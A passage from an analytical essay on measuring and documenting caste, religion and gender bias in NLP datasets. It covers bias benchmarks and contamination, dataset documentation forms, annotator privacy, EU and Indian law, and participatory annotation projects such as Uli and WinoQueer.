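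Developers can also train a model to say "unknown" whenever a question names a religion or a caste. Vedula and colleagues' results suggest that this leaves the association in place, since the open models they tested were much more biased when the text only hinted at a group. Paired sentences avoid this problem because the tester reads the model's probabilities directly, so the model can't refuse, but they reveal less about what a user would see.

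Answering "unknown" can also be a mistake. If a text states that the Dalit woman performed the operation, and a model answers "unknown" when asked who the surgeon was, it has failed to recognise her as the surgeon. BBQ's bias score for questions whose text gives the answer excludes "unknown" responses, so only the accuracy figure would show this error.

### Tests that models may have seen

BBQ has been public for more than four years and is still in use, for example in *MASCRDM* (2026), a system for checking models' compliance during training. Because developers collect training text from the web, a model may have seen the questions and their answers, which researchers call contamination. The model could then do well from memory without being any less biased on new questions.

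There is little direct evidence that models have memorised these benchmarks. *BharatBBQ* suggests that Sarvam, an Indian model, may have done so, as its bias scores on BBQ's ambiguous questions were close to zero. But on the paper's second score, 25% to 70% of Sarvam's answers fitted a stereotype, depending on the category. Hardly any would have done so if Sarvam had memorised the correct answer, "unknown". Its bias scores were probably low only because it picked both groups about equally often.

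A better check would compare old questions with new ones on the same subject. *BharatBBQ* already allows this for religion, with 15 templates unchanged from BBQ and 11 new ones. If a model did well on the old templates and badly on the new ones, it might have memorized the old ones, or the new ones might be harder. Keeping some questions unpublished would protect them from memorization for longer.

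### The case for imperfect tests

People who use these benchmarks can reply that a faulty test still detects a large difference. Kumar's results support this. When Kumar artificially raised a model's preference for stereotypes by 0.06, the statistical test detected the change 94% of the time, and it produced no false positives in 34,800 comparisons. Random faults, such as typos and irrelevant pairs, mostly pull a paired-sentence score towards 50%, so they can't easily explain a score far above 50%. Blodgett and colleagues worried that their criticism might discourage people from testing models at all.

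This defence is strongest when two models answer the same items, because the same faults affect both. It is weaker when comparing a model's caste score with its religion score, since the caste items may contain cruder stereotypes. It also doesn't help with small gaps. Kumar's test detected a shift of 0.02 only 19% of the time, and would have needed about 850 items per language to detect one reliably. *BharatBBQ* has 3,864 caste questions in each language, but they are variations on 25 templates. A flaw in one template affects every question made from it, so for judging small differences in caste bias, the number of independent items is closer to 25 than to 3,864.

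## What does documenting a dataset reveal, and does it reduce harm?

The wrong label on the reply to the doctor had causes that nobody could see in the finished dataset, such as the search words and an instruction sheet that left out caste. Since 2018, researchers have designed several standard forms for recording these details. Dataset makers answer the questions on a form and publish the answers with the data.

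### The main forms

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed a form specifically for language data. They were worried about developers building technology from one population's language and using it on another. A data statement therefore describes the speakers (who include writers), the annotators and the people who wrote the annotation guidelines. It also covers why the dataset's makers chose the texts, which variety of the language the texts are in, and the situation in which people produced them. One public copy of the form, *datastatement template*, has a line for race or ethnicity "according to locally appropriate categories", which in India could include caste.

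Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) based *Datasheets for Datasets* on a practice in electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its test results and recommended uses. Their datasheet suits any kind of data and covers each stage from the reasons for collecting it to its maintenance after release. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they oppose filling in the form automatically because they want a dataset's creators to think about their choices. The question on sensitive data includes racial or ethnic origin and religious beliefs among its examples, but not caste.

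In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) present a shorter summary they designed at Google for readers with different jobs, such as engineers, lawyers and policy staff. It covers 31 topics at up to three levels of detail. For caste, the first level would be whether the dataset contains information about it. The second would be whether the makers recorded it on purpose or a reader could infer it, for example from surnames. The third would be why they included it and how that might affect the dataset's use. Pushkarna and colleagues found third-level questions the hardest to answer, because people have to put their assumptions into words.

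*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) covers only the labelling, from the wording of the task to the dataset's release. Its questions include whether any perspectives deserved priority, whether the annotators included the people a model will affect, and whether annotators can later withdraw their data.

| Form | What it records about annotators | What it could reveal about the reply to the doctor |
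|---|---|---|
| Data statement | Their social background | Whether anyone who knew about caste labelled it |
| Datasheet | Their role, such as student or crowdworker, and their pay | That the team searched for slurs, and whether it kept the text it removed |
| Data Card | How they labelled, and the rules for settling disagreements | That the majority's label replaced three votes |
| CrowdWorkSheets | How the team chose, paid and instructed them | The exact instructions, without the word "caste" |

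In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) recommend that anyone who labels data with a language model record the exact model and version, the prompt, the sampling settings and how the labels were checked.

### Why describe the annotators at all?

*Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) argues that crowdsourcing platforms treat workers as interchangeable and that teams usually choose them by their past accuracy. Yet people from different communities can interpret the same task differently, and a platform's workers rarely represent society as a whole. In their later paper, Díaz and colleagues cite research suggesting that educated young men from the upper levels of local hierarchies are overrepresented in online crowds in poorer countries. An Indian team that hired whoever was available might therefore hire few Dalit women without noticing.

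They also treat experience as a kind of expertise. In a study by Desmond Patton and colleagues, people with ties to Chicago neighbourhoods labelled tweets by young people involved in gangs. Their labels differed significantly from those of social work graduate students, although the students had been trained for the task.

In the American studies described earlier, though, annotators' beliefs mattered more on average than their demographic groups, so a reader may learn little about the labels from a line such as "three women, two men". But there are exceptions for particular kinds of text, and nobody can look for them in a dataset that records nothing about its annotators. The evidence supports recording annotators' relevant beliefs and experience as well as their demographics, but not assuming that a dataset is biased just because one group labelled it.

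### A real data statement

The data statement for *The ComMA Dataset V0.2*, the collection of social media comments that uses one label for caste and class prejudice, is unusually detailed. It gives the age, gender, religion, town, education and languages of eight annotators, and the political leanings of six of them, four centrist and two leftist.

| Language of the comments | Annotators | Religion |
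|---|---|---|
| Hindi and English | 4 men | 4 Hindu |
| Bangla | 2 women, 1 man | 2 Hindu, 1 Muslim |
| Meitei | 1 woman | 1 Hindu |

The team looked for videos and channels that attracted abuse of women and religious minorities, especially Muslims. In the training data, 1,175 of the 5,615 Hindi and English comments are labelled as showing gender bias and 1,213 as showing religious bias. A user can infer from the list of annotators, if it is complete, that no woman or Muslim judged any of these comments.

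The user can't infer that the labels are wrong, because four Hindu men may recognise most abuse of Muslim women. High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right either. In a second test, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements, alpha for the Hindi comments was between 0.75 and 0.93, but this came from only two annotators. To check the labels, a user could ask Muslim women to relabel a few hundred comments, and the data statement shows where to start.

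A user learns much less about caste. The statement doesn't give the annotators' castes, even though caste or class prejudice is one of the labels, so a user can't tell whether any of them were Dalit. In the agreement tests, the team found comments with this label only in the Bangla sample, where alpha for the label was 0.49, the lowest of any Bangla category.

To illustrate caste prejudice, the paper prints a Hindi comment complaining that all but one or two of the central government's top 10 or 20 ministers are "15 percent" people. The comment doesn't mention reservation, but the English translation adds the word, which turns these people into beneficiaries of a quota. The central government's quota for the Scheduled Castes is 15 percent, but another comment in the paper puts the General category's share of the population at under 15 percent. If this writer meant the General category, the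 comment is a complaint that dominant castes hold nearly all the top posts, and the paper has presented criticism of caste privilege as caste prejudice. Knowing the annotators' castes wouldn't prove which reading is right, but printing the original beside the translation at least lets a Hindi reader raise the question.

According to the statement, the speakers' identities are unknown beyond their language, and there is no data to support the assumption that most were Indian or Bangladeshi. A user therefore can't check whether a model trained on the dataset flags Dalit writers more often than others, or whether women wrote any of the comments labelled as biased against women.

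The paper's word counts are a better warning about the trained model. The word "muslims" appears 184 times, and 153 of those (83%) are in comments labelled as aggressive or biased. The share is 53% for "muslim" and 44% for "hindu". A classifier could learn to treat the plural "muslims" as itself a sign of abuse, as with the word "Dalit" in the earlier invented example.

Even a careful data statement can contain mistakes. This one lists one Meitei annotator, but the paper's agreement tests used five and then three, so it doesn't describe everyone who labelled comments. It gives the language code for Hindi as "he", which is the code for Hebrew. It also describes annotators as working "individually and without consultation with each other", but according to the paper they continuously discussed their decisions. Both could be true at different stages, but users can't tell how independent the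 labels are. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains, and the same applies to a data statement.

### How often researchers describe their annotators

Most papers reveal far less than this one. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from the main language-technology conferences and one journal. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract the details. They had first checked it on 72 tasks, where it matched the agreed human answers about as well as people matched each other (alpha 0.61 against 0.59).

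| Reported in the paper | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Annotators' gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |
| Training for the task | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Full annotation guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |

The figure for education overstates how often papers report it, because the researchers told the model to count education as reported whenever a paper called its annotators experts. The researchers also found the papers by searching for terms such as "manual annotation", which probably favours authors who take annotation seriously. They didn't look for caste or religion, so the audit can't show how often papers report them.

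Papers on subjects such as hate speech and bias described their annotators somewhat more often than other papers did. But their overall reporting wasn't consistently better, even though an annotator's background is most likely to matter on these subjects.

In 2022 the conferences introduced a checklist that asks authors about their data and annotators, but it seems to have had little immediate effect. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details reported for it. Scores were already rising before 2022, went up slightly that year, and then rose more slowly. The checklist may have formalized what good teams already did. It may also have helped weaker conferences catch up, since the gap between conferences narrowed, but the study can't separate the checklist's effect from other changes at the time.

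### How complete are the cards?

Many people find datasets on websites such as Hugging Face, where each one comes with a "dataset card". In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang (2024) analysed 7,433 of these cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had text in every section that the Hugging Face community suggests, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Good cards may attract users, but volunteers may also improve the cards of datasets that are already popular.

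*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets from four websites for particular facts, a harder test than whether every section contains text. Very few datasets had documentation with even half of the relevant facts. Only two of the 100 had documentation that included uses to avoid, and none had an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people in it. The researchers presented this work in 2023, so the data are older than the publication date suggests.

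Of the four sites, only Hugging Face had any datasets that described the people who cleaned or labelled the data, and 11 of its 25 did. That was partly because its dataset card has tags for this, though a tag such as "crowdsourced" gives much less detail than a data statement. The other sites did better on facts that their own forms requested. Every dataset on two of them stated its licence, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. A website could therefore probably increase the reporting of annotators' backgrounds by adding a field for it, though this wouldn't ensure that the answers were accurate.

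*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found a similar imbalance in 321 Hugging Face cards. About two-thirds described the dataset's structure, but only 17% described how it was created and 9% discussed considerations for using it. These figures date from 2022 and documentation may have improved since, but the parts usually missing were the ones a reader would need to find annotation bias.

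### Does it change what developers do?

The most detailed evidence comes from Pushkarna and colleagues' account of two teams at Google. One team was building a dataset of biographies because translation models were inferring people's gender from their names. Writing the Data Card took about 20 hours. It led the team to reconsider how they had chosen the biographies and to agree on what they meant by gender, which delayed the project. They settled on the labels "masculine", "feminine" and "neutral", the last for biographies of groups. Documentation changed the dataset, but it still left out non-binary people, and the finished card justified the omission.

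The other team had labelled people in photographs by apparent age and gender. Reviewers noticed on the card that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown" and asked why. The team found that many of the people were too small in the photographs to judge, and added an explanation. The labels stayed the same, but later users would know why so many were unknown.

Pushkarna and colleagues designed the cards they reported on, and had no comparison group of teams working without them. They also report that teams often copied a finished card from a similar dataset instead of starting with the blank form, which spread "identical but inaccurate responses". Others wrote "N/A" when they weren't sure. Copying would be especially risky for caste, because a card copied from an American dataset could carry over a statement that the data contain no sensitive information about ancestry.

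Karen Boyd's 2021 study, cited in *Right the docs* (2023), reports in its title that datasheets help engineers "notice and understand ethical issues in training data". Engineers must notice a problem before they can fix it, but they may lack the budget to relabel the data or the authority to reject the dataset.

No published study appears to have tested whether documenting a dataset reduces harm to the people a model affects. Researchers could test this by giving some teams a dataset with its data statement and other teams the same dataset without it, then comparing the errors the teams' filters make on posts about Dalits or Muslims.

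Documentation also has drawbacks. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) warns that a card can cause harm if nobody updates it when the dataset changes, and that demanding standards may make publishing harder for researchers with little money. Such standards could hinder the small groups most likely to produce data in languages such as Santali. For these groups, documenting the search terms, the instructions and a paragraph about the annotators would be more useful than half-finishing 31 topics.

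### Privacy when there are only five annotators

The earlier example of a Dalit woman from Nagpur included her town, but broader details can also identify someone. Suppose a project has five annotators and publishes each one's legal caste category (four options), religion (four options) and gender (two options), which allows 32 combinations. If all were equally common, there would be a 72% chance that no two annotators shared one. Real groups are very unequal in size, so two annotators from a large group might well match, but a Dalit Buddhist woman would probably still be the only annotator with her combination.

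The *ComMA* statement already comes close to this. It gives each annotator's age, religion, town and degree, and names the dataset's curators and their institutions. Anyone who knows the team could probably match some of the descriptions to names. The statement leaves out caste, which may have been an oversight but also protected the annotators.

There are several ways to publish less.

| Method | What a reader can check | Weakness with five annotators |
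|---|---|---|
| A profile of each person | Exactly which backgrounds the team had | Colleagues can recognise people |
| Group totals | Whether a community took part at all | A total of one may point to a person |
| Full profiles for approved researchers only | Whether labels differ with background | Somebody has to guard the file, and five people are too few to compare groups |
| Self-description | What the annotators themselves think matters | Answers are hard to compare, and silence is ambiguous |

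Denton and colleagues and Díaz and colleagues both favour reporting group totals. Kunilovskaya and colleagues reprint a good example by Janosch Haber and colleagues, whose 14 annotators labelled online attacks in Indonesian and other languages. The annotators could type in their own ethnicity, and one declined. The example gives separate totals for ethnicity, gender and age, so a reader can't combine them into profiles, but five of the ethnic descriptions still apply to only one person each.

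Demographic totals become riskier when a team also releases each annotator's labels, which Denton and colleagues also recommend. Suppose a paper reports one Dalit among five annotators, and only annotator 3 marked veiled caste insults as hateful. Readers would guess that annotator 3 is the Dalit. They might be wrong, since a Brahmin who studies caste could label the same way, but even a wrong guess could cause trouble. The team could avoid this by sharing individual labels only with approved researchers, or by publishing only how many people chose each label.

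Restricted access protects annotators better but keeps out some of the people best placed to criticise the dataset. A university might approve a professor's request and refuse one from a small Dalit organisation. Self-description gives annotators the most control. For example, Meena could write that she has often heard remarks about quotas, without naming her caste or her town. A reader may even learn more about her labels from that sentence than from the words "Scheduled Caste".

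For a team of five annotators, the safest useful option is probably a short joint description that all five have approved, with no individual profiles. A project with a hundred annotators could publish totals and leave out any group with fewer than, say, ten members. In both cases, researchers have to ask the annotators' permission before the work starts, because an annotator can't take back a detail once strangers have downloaded it. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also warn that researchers shouldn't respond to calls for more demographic data by collecting it where that is unsafe.

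### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes some documentation compulsory. Under Article 10, developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications, must track where their data came from and how people labelled and cleaned it. They must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and the data must suit the place where people will use the system. An annex requires technical documentation of the data's origin and labelling, and uses the word "datasheets". Regulators can ask to see this documentation, but developers don't have to publish it.

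None of these rules requires a description of the annotators' backgrounds. Filters for social media posts aren't on the high-risk list, so Article 10 wouldn't normally cover the filter that let through the reply to the doctor. The Act's rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, so developers need to check which date is in force.

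Under a separate duty, companies that have released a new general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, in the EU since August 2025 must publish a summary of its training content. They have until August 2027 to do so for older models. The Commission's template covers the main datasets, the use of synthetic text, and the web domains that supplied the most scraped material, but not who labelled the data. A summary would show whether a model relied heavily on mainstream newspapers. It might not show whether the company had collected anything from the small Bahujan publishers described earlier, because large companies need to list only the top tenth of domains by amount of content.

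European privacy law gives extra protection to information about religious beliefs and racial or ethnic origin. It doesn't name caste, so whether caste counts as ethnic origin is open to dispute. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such protected information to find and correct bias, but only if other data isn't adequate, and they must delete it afterwards.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no special category for sensitive information, so an annotator's caste gets the same legal protection as her phone number. A 2019 bill would have listed caste, tribe and religious belief as sensitive, but Parliament never passed it. Under the 2023 Act, an organisation that relies on consent has to explain why it wants the data and let people withdraw consent. The government issued the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months, until May 2027,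 to meet the main duties.

The Act exempts research and statistics if nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person and the researchers follow the standards in the rules. It also doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. A team could therefore collect the doctor's own public post without her consent under this law. It is less clear whether the exception for public data would cover a caste that a program guessed from her surname.

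## What changes when the people affected help to make the dataset?

In participatory annotation, members of the affected groups help to define, collect or label the data. This is meant to add their judgement, which documentation can't do even when it shows, for example, that no Dalit woman labelled a dataset. In some projects, participants only fill in a survey, while in others they can change the questions.

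### Uli

Uli is a browser extension that hides abusive posts from the person who installs it. Tattle, an Indian group of technologists and researchers, built it with the Centre for Internet and Society. Between July and October 2021, the team held interviews and focus groups with more than thirty activists and researchers who work on gender and minority rights in South Asia. According to *The Uli Dataset*, the participants didn't mind if the filter removed too much, since it would affect only what its users saw. They also wanted it to catch posts that platforms leave up because no rule forbids them. The team therefore used a broader definition of abuse than most platforms do.

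The participants supplied slurs, which the team used to search Twitter. With posts by known abusers and replies to prominent women added, the collection came to 1.3 million posts from 2018 to 2021. The team scored these posts with models trained on older abuse datasets, then sampled from low, middling and high scores to choose about 8,000 posts each in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English.

This procedure limited what the activists could correct. The reply to the doctor contains no slur, so it would have entered the collection only if the stranger was a known abuser or the doctor was well known. The participants had stressed that abuse depends on who is speaking to whom, but the team replaced all user names in the posts, so the annotators couldn't tell who either person was.

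### One question becomes two

Four team members, all of marginalised genders, spent three months labelling small batches and reduced a long list of types of abuse to two questions: whether a post was gendered abuse, and whether its language was explicit or aggressive. Pairs of outside annotators then labelled a hundred posts at a time and discussed their disagreements. Some had misunderstood the guidelines. Others had imagined different recipients for the same post, so the team split the first question in two. Annotators now judged whether a post was gendered abuse in itself, and whether it would be if someone sent it to a person of a marginalised gender or sexuality.

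Tattle's *Making of Uli*, a January 2022 newsletter, gives another reason for the division. The team believed that abuse aimed at a particular person does more harm, because it drives journalists and activists out of public discussion. One example taunts someone about what their community is doing in Afghanistan. It doesn't mention gender, but the team would count it as gendered abuse if the recipient was a woman.

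The published descriptions disagree about which question is which.

| Where the description appears | Label 1 | Label 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tattle's newsletter | Abuse in itself | Abuse if sent to someone of a marginalised gender or sexuality |
| The paper's final list, wording of the questions | Abuse when not directed at such a person | Abuse when directed at such a person |
| The paper's final list, explanations of the questions | Posts that become abuse only when directed at such a person | Misogynist, sexist or transphobic posts |
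| Overview of a later contest | Abuse when directed at such a person | Abuse when not directed at such a person |

The paper's explanations seem to be swapped, because each fits the other question. *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection in Indic Languages* (Vaidya, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) reverses the questions themselves.

The labels support the newsletter's order of the questions. A post that is abusive in itself should also be abusive when someone sends it to a woman, so the question about a recipient should get more yeses. According to the paper's appendix, fifteen of the annotators said yes to label 2 alone a total of 5,854 times and to label 1 alone 801 times. Label 2 is therefore almost certainly the question about a recipient. More than half of those 801 answers came from one Hindi annotator, who may have understood the questions differently. Anyone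 who relied on the contest's description to train a model on label 1 may have built a narrower filter than they intended.

### What the activists' labels show

Twenty annotators started and sixteen finished, six for Hindi and five each for English and Tamil. Vaidya and colleagues give the number as eighteen. At least a third said they came from vulnerable caste or religious backgrounds, as Dalits or Muslims. The table is based on the assumption that the labels follow the newsletter's order.

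| | English | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 7,638 | 7,714 | 7,914 |
| Posts with only one annotator | 79% | 79% | 81% |
| Alpha, abuse in itself | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Alpha, abuse if sent to such a person | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Alpha, explicit or aggressive | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Best model's macro-F1 on the three labels, in the same order | 0.77, 0.70, 0.74 | 0.74, 0.73, 0.81 | 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 |

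Dividing the question captured a real distinction, since at least one annotator answered the two questions differently on 6,058 posts, about a quarter of the total. But annotators still disagreed, and the question about a recipient had the lowest agreement in all three languages. The paper gives no agreement figure for the undivided question, so we can't tell whether dividing it improved agreement.

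The team released every annotator's labels, but users can see disagreement on only about a fifth of the posts. If only Meena had labelled the reply to the doctor, it would have entered the dataset as abuse, because nobody could have outvoted her. Rohit's label alone would have marked it as harmless, with no sign that anyone might object.

The models' scores also depend on this arrangement, because the team trained the models on posts with one annotator and tested them on the rest, using the majority's label as the correct answer. In the later contest, only two of the nine registered teams submitted a system, and the better system scored 0.616 on label 1. The contest split the posts differently, so this score isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

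What a user sees also depends on how the filter uses the labels. In January 2022, Tattle planned to hide only posts that met all three descriptions. The reply to the doctor is polite, so it would have stayed on her screen even if every annotator had labelled it abuse.

Tattle has continued to expand the list of slurs. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Expanded Indian Language Data Set Mitigates Hate Speech Online in India, Elsewhere* (2024), by April 2024 the list had more than 600 entries, also covered Malayalam, and gave context for each entry. That context could help with words such as the Rajasthani "onion".

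### The women of Kannauj

Most of Uli's annotators came from large cities. For *Akal Badi ya Bias*, Hada, Diddee and colleagues (2024) went to Kannauj, a district of Uttar Pradesh, to try to include women whom such projects seldom reach. They had first searched for gender-biased Hindi sentences in news, social media and translated datasets. Depending on the method, between 0% and 36% of the sentences they checked were biased, so they turned to fieldwork.

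The project began with a workshop in Lucknow for 14 women aged 18 to 24, most of them university students. Hindi has no exact equivalent of "bias", and the usual substitutes mean something closer to discrimination or favouritism, so the organisers used role-play and a story about two frogs. The women tended to call the female frog afraid or weak and the male one brave or curious, though some called him stupid. They grew too tired to agree on a definition of gender bias, but they produced more than 80 sentences that illustrated it.

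In Kannauj, 15 women judged how biased Hindi sentences were, using an app run by Karya, a company that offers paid digital work to people on low incomes. Of these women, 93% said they belonged to a marginalised caste, and a third had not passed the tenth grade. GPT-3.5 had generated the 2,000 sentences in English, and people had translated them into Hindi. After two hours of training by video call, each woman went through 261 sets of four sentences and picked the most biased and the least biased in each set.

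Agreement was 0.08, close to chance. It rose only to 0.11 when the researchers removed answers given in under 30 seconds. In 30% of the answers, annotators chose the same sentence as both the most and the least biased. Somebody choosing at random would do this 25% of the time, so many of the answers probably contain no information about gender bias.

The women explained why in interviews. Many hadn't understood the training, and they found the sentences too formal or meaningless. A review by native speakers supported their criticism of the sentences, finding that about 30% didn't suit rural India. Some used words like "dating" and "cowboy", and others were about Thanksgiving or mowing the lawn.

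The result is therefore weak evidence of how rural women see gender bias, and it doesn't show that they are worse annotators than city people. Hada and colleagues contrast them with an urban group that did well with the same method, but that group judged different sentences, in English. A fairer test would give both groups sentences from the Lucknow workshop and ask a simpler question, such as whether a remark would bother them.

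The women of Kannauj had less influence than Uli's annotators. The women judged model-written sentences using a method others had chosen, and explained the problems only after the work was done. A trial with three of them might have revealed problems such as the cowboys before all 15 began.

### Asking people which stereotypes hurt them

Other projects collect stereotypes from a community instead of asking its members to judge texts. Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *WinoQueer*, asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes had harmed them personally. The researchers then read the answers and extracted 182 claims, which they combined with names and sentence templates to make 45,540 pairs. Each pair makes the same claim about an LGBTQ+ person and a straight or cisgender person. (A cisgender person is someone who isn't transgender.)

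Twenty small and now old language models preferred the version about the LGBTQ+ person in 66.5% of pairs on average, where 50% would mean no preference. The average was 60% for the word "queer" and 76% for "asexual". A benchmark that treated LGBTQ+ people as a single group would not have shown this difference.

Felkner and colleagues also tested whether a community's own writing reduces bias better than other people's writing about it. They trained 16 of the models further on either news articles about LGBTQ+ subjects or tweets found through hashtags such as #transrightsarehumanrights. They report that the average score fell by 10.3 points after training on news and 18.0 after training on tweets. The scores in their table give falls of 9.3 and 17.0, because the reported changes for one model are wrong.

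The tweets' advantage is smaller than it looks, because training on them pushed half of the models below 50, meaning that those models now more often gave a higher probability to the insults about straight people. The average distance from 50 was 16.5 points before the extra training, 9.2 after news and 7.5 after tweets. The tweets still did slightly better, but they differ from news in style as well as authorship, and nobody checked who had written them.

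SPICE, the survey of Indian stereotypes described earlier, did include caste. Its team surveyed students at public universities because these have quotas, and paid each student 1,000 rupees for between 5 and 15 stereotypes. Even so, only 6% of the 655 valid responses came from people who identified as Scheduled Caste and 4% from Scheduled Tribe, against 55% from the General category. So about 39 respondents were from the Scheduled Castes, who make up about a sixth of India's population. The survey accepted answers only in English and didn't cover the North-East.

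Despite these gaps, the responses helped a test detect more stereotyped inferences. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* tested four models on pairs of sentences such as "The Punjabi person bought a cake" and "The alcoholic person bought a cake". A model makes a stereotyped inference if it labels the second sentence as following from the first. With regional stereotypes from earlier datasets, the models did this in 6% to 9% of cases. After the team added SPICE's regional stereotypes, the models did this in 11% to 16% of cases, because the earlier lists had missed stereotypes on which they did worse.

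*SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 304 stereotypes made with 43 speakers of 16 languages, all of whom are co-authors. The speakers wrote stereotypes they knew, translated one another's, marked where each was familiar, and settled difficult cases by discussion. They also agreed on the categories, which gave them more say than respondents to the other surveys had. Those categories include neither caste nor religion, although three of the languages, Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, are South Asian. The project recruited people for the languages they spoke, not for belonging to a group harmed by stereotypes.

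Later users of a dataset can also drop what participants wrote. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) reused SHADES with automatic scoring that required each sentence to name a group first and then an attribute. Only 194 of the 304 stereotypes met the requirements in English, and 158 in Chinese. The claim that working women can't be good mothers failed because swapping "women" for "men" would also require changing "mothers".

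*SAFARI* (2026) shows that a survey needn't be in English. Its 410 participants in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa supplied 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 African languages. *SAFARI* used telephone interviews in those African languages, which suit people who speak a language more than they write it. The same approach could reach Santali speakers, or Dalit farm labourers whom a university survey would miss.

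### Can a model read the answers instead?

In *GPT is Not an Annotator*, Felkner, Thompson and May (2024) compared people with GPT-3.5 at turning survey answers into test sentences. They surveyed 203 Jewish adults about antisemitic stereotypes and built a benchmark called WinoSemitism from the answers. They then had GPT-3.5 extract claims from the same answers and from answers to the earlier LGBTQ+ survey.

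Of the model's extractions from the LGBTQ+ answers, 38% were correct and another 22% needed only grammatical repairs. But 31% stated something the respondent hadn't written, and 6% reversed the meaning, a figure that rose to 29% for lesbian respondents. Many of these women had described men catcalling them, but the model produced "Lesbians catcall others", so a benchmark built this way would present the victims as perpetrators.

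The errors also changed the test results. If the two versions of a benchmark measured the same thing, models that score high on one should also score high on the other. For the LGBTQ+ survey, scores on the human version explained only 14% of the variation in scores on GPT's version, compared with 73% for the Jewish survey.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these error rates don't describe current models. The researchers also judged the extractions by their own reading of the answers, without asking the respondents. A newer model could suggest claims for each respondent to correct, which would save the researchers time and keep respondents involved.

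### Participation without power

Critics object that people can take part in a project without having power over it. Mona Sloane and colleagues argued in 2020 that participation is often unrecognised work or a consultation with little effect. Abeba Birhane and colleagues warned in 2022 that organisations can use participation to make a project look legitimate. The projects here differ considerably in what participants could decide.

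| Project | What participants did | What others decided |
|---|---|---|
| Uli | Supplied slurs, influenced the questions, labelled posts | Which posts to label and when the filter hides one |
| Kannauj | Ranked sentences | The sentences, the method and the training |
| WinoQueer | Described stereotypes that had harmed them | Which claims to extract and how to score models |
| SPICE | Named groups and stereotypes | The languages, the places and the test |
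| SHADES | Wrote and translated stereotypes, agreed on categories | Later users choose which items to keep |

Partial influence can still matter, despite the critics' objection. Uli's annotators couldn't choose the posts, but their disagreements changed the question everyone answered. WinoQueer's respondents had no say in the scoring, but without them the benchmark would have contained only stereotypes the researchers already knew. The objection is stronger for Kannauj, where the women's answers changed nothing until the study was over.

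Annotators also lose control over how their labels are used once a dataset is public. Uli's licence lets anyone reuse the labels, including a company whose filter the annotators would oppose. The release replaces annotators' names with codes, but the paper names nearly all of the annotators, so the privacy risk described earlier for small teams applies here too. An activist group could reduce both risks by requiring its approval for each use of the individual labels.

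Technology companies, universities and civic-technology groups ran the five projects in the table. No Dalit or Adivasi organisation ran any of them. If a Dalit women's organisation controlled the budget, it might prefer to build an archive of abuse to show to the police or a platform, rather than a filter. Uli's interviews did lead to tools for saving posts as well as hiding them.

### A few people standing for many

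A small group of activists can't represent all Dalit women. Activists have spent years thinking about abuse, so they may notice things that other women don't, or object to things that other women accept. Members of one community also disagree about reclaimed slurs, as the earlier study of posts containing them found.

Surveys reach more people but still under-represent some groups. Most of the WinoSemitism respondents were white Americans, and very few were Sephardi or Mizrahi Jews, whose families come mainly from Spain, North Africa and the Middle East. Nearly all the stereotypes respondents gave were about Jews in general, so the benchmark is of little use for measuring prejudice against these smaller groups. WinoQueer under-represents older people, Black and Hispanic Americans, and people outside the United States.

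Defenders of participation can answer that activists are there for their expertise, as a doctor is on a medical panel. That is a good reason to consult them about what a remark means, but a weaker one for treating their labels as the opinion of a whole caste. A project could have a few experts write the questions and a larger, more varied group answer them. Uli did the first part, and SPICE and SAFARI show how to recruit the larger group.

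### Distress, pay and cost

When the people most hurt by abuse help to make a dataset, they also have to read a great deal of it. Uli's sixteen annotators labelled an average of about 2,000 posts each. Felkner and colleagues describe annotators spending hours on accounts of violence against their own communities, and compare the work to content moderation, which can cause lasting trauma. They didn't measure the distress, so its scale is unknown.

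Uli's annotators could skip any post or leave the project, and four of the original twenty left, though the paper doesn't attribute this to distress. In Kannauj, the researchers limited the number of sets, mixed mild sentences with harsh ones, and let the women skip and report any that made them uncomfortable. These precautions seem sensible, but nobody tested whether they worked. A short questionnaire on mood and sleep before and after the work would be a first test.

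Leaving affected people out of the labelling spares them from reading abusive posts, but it also removes their judgement. A team could instead give them only the posts that need that judgement. Anyone can recognise a death threat, so Meena could label just the veiled remarks and disputed posts.

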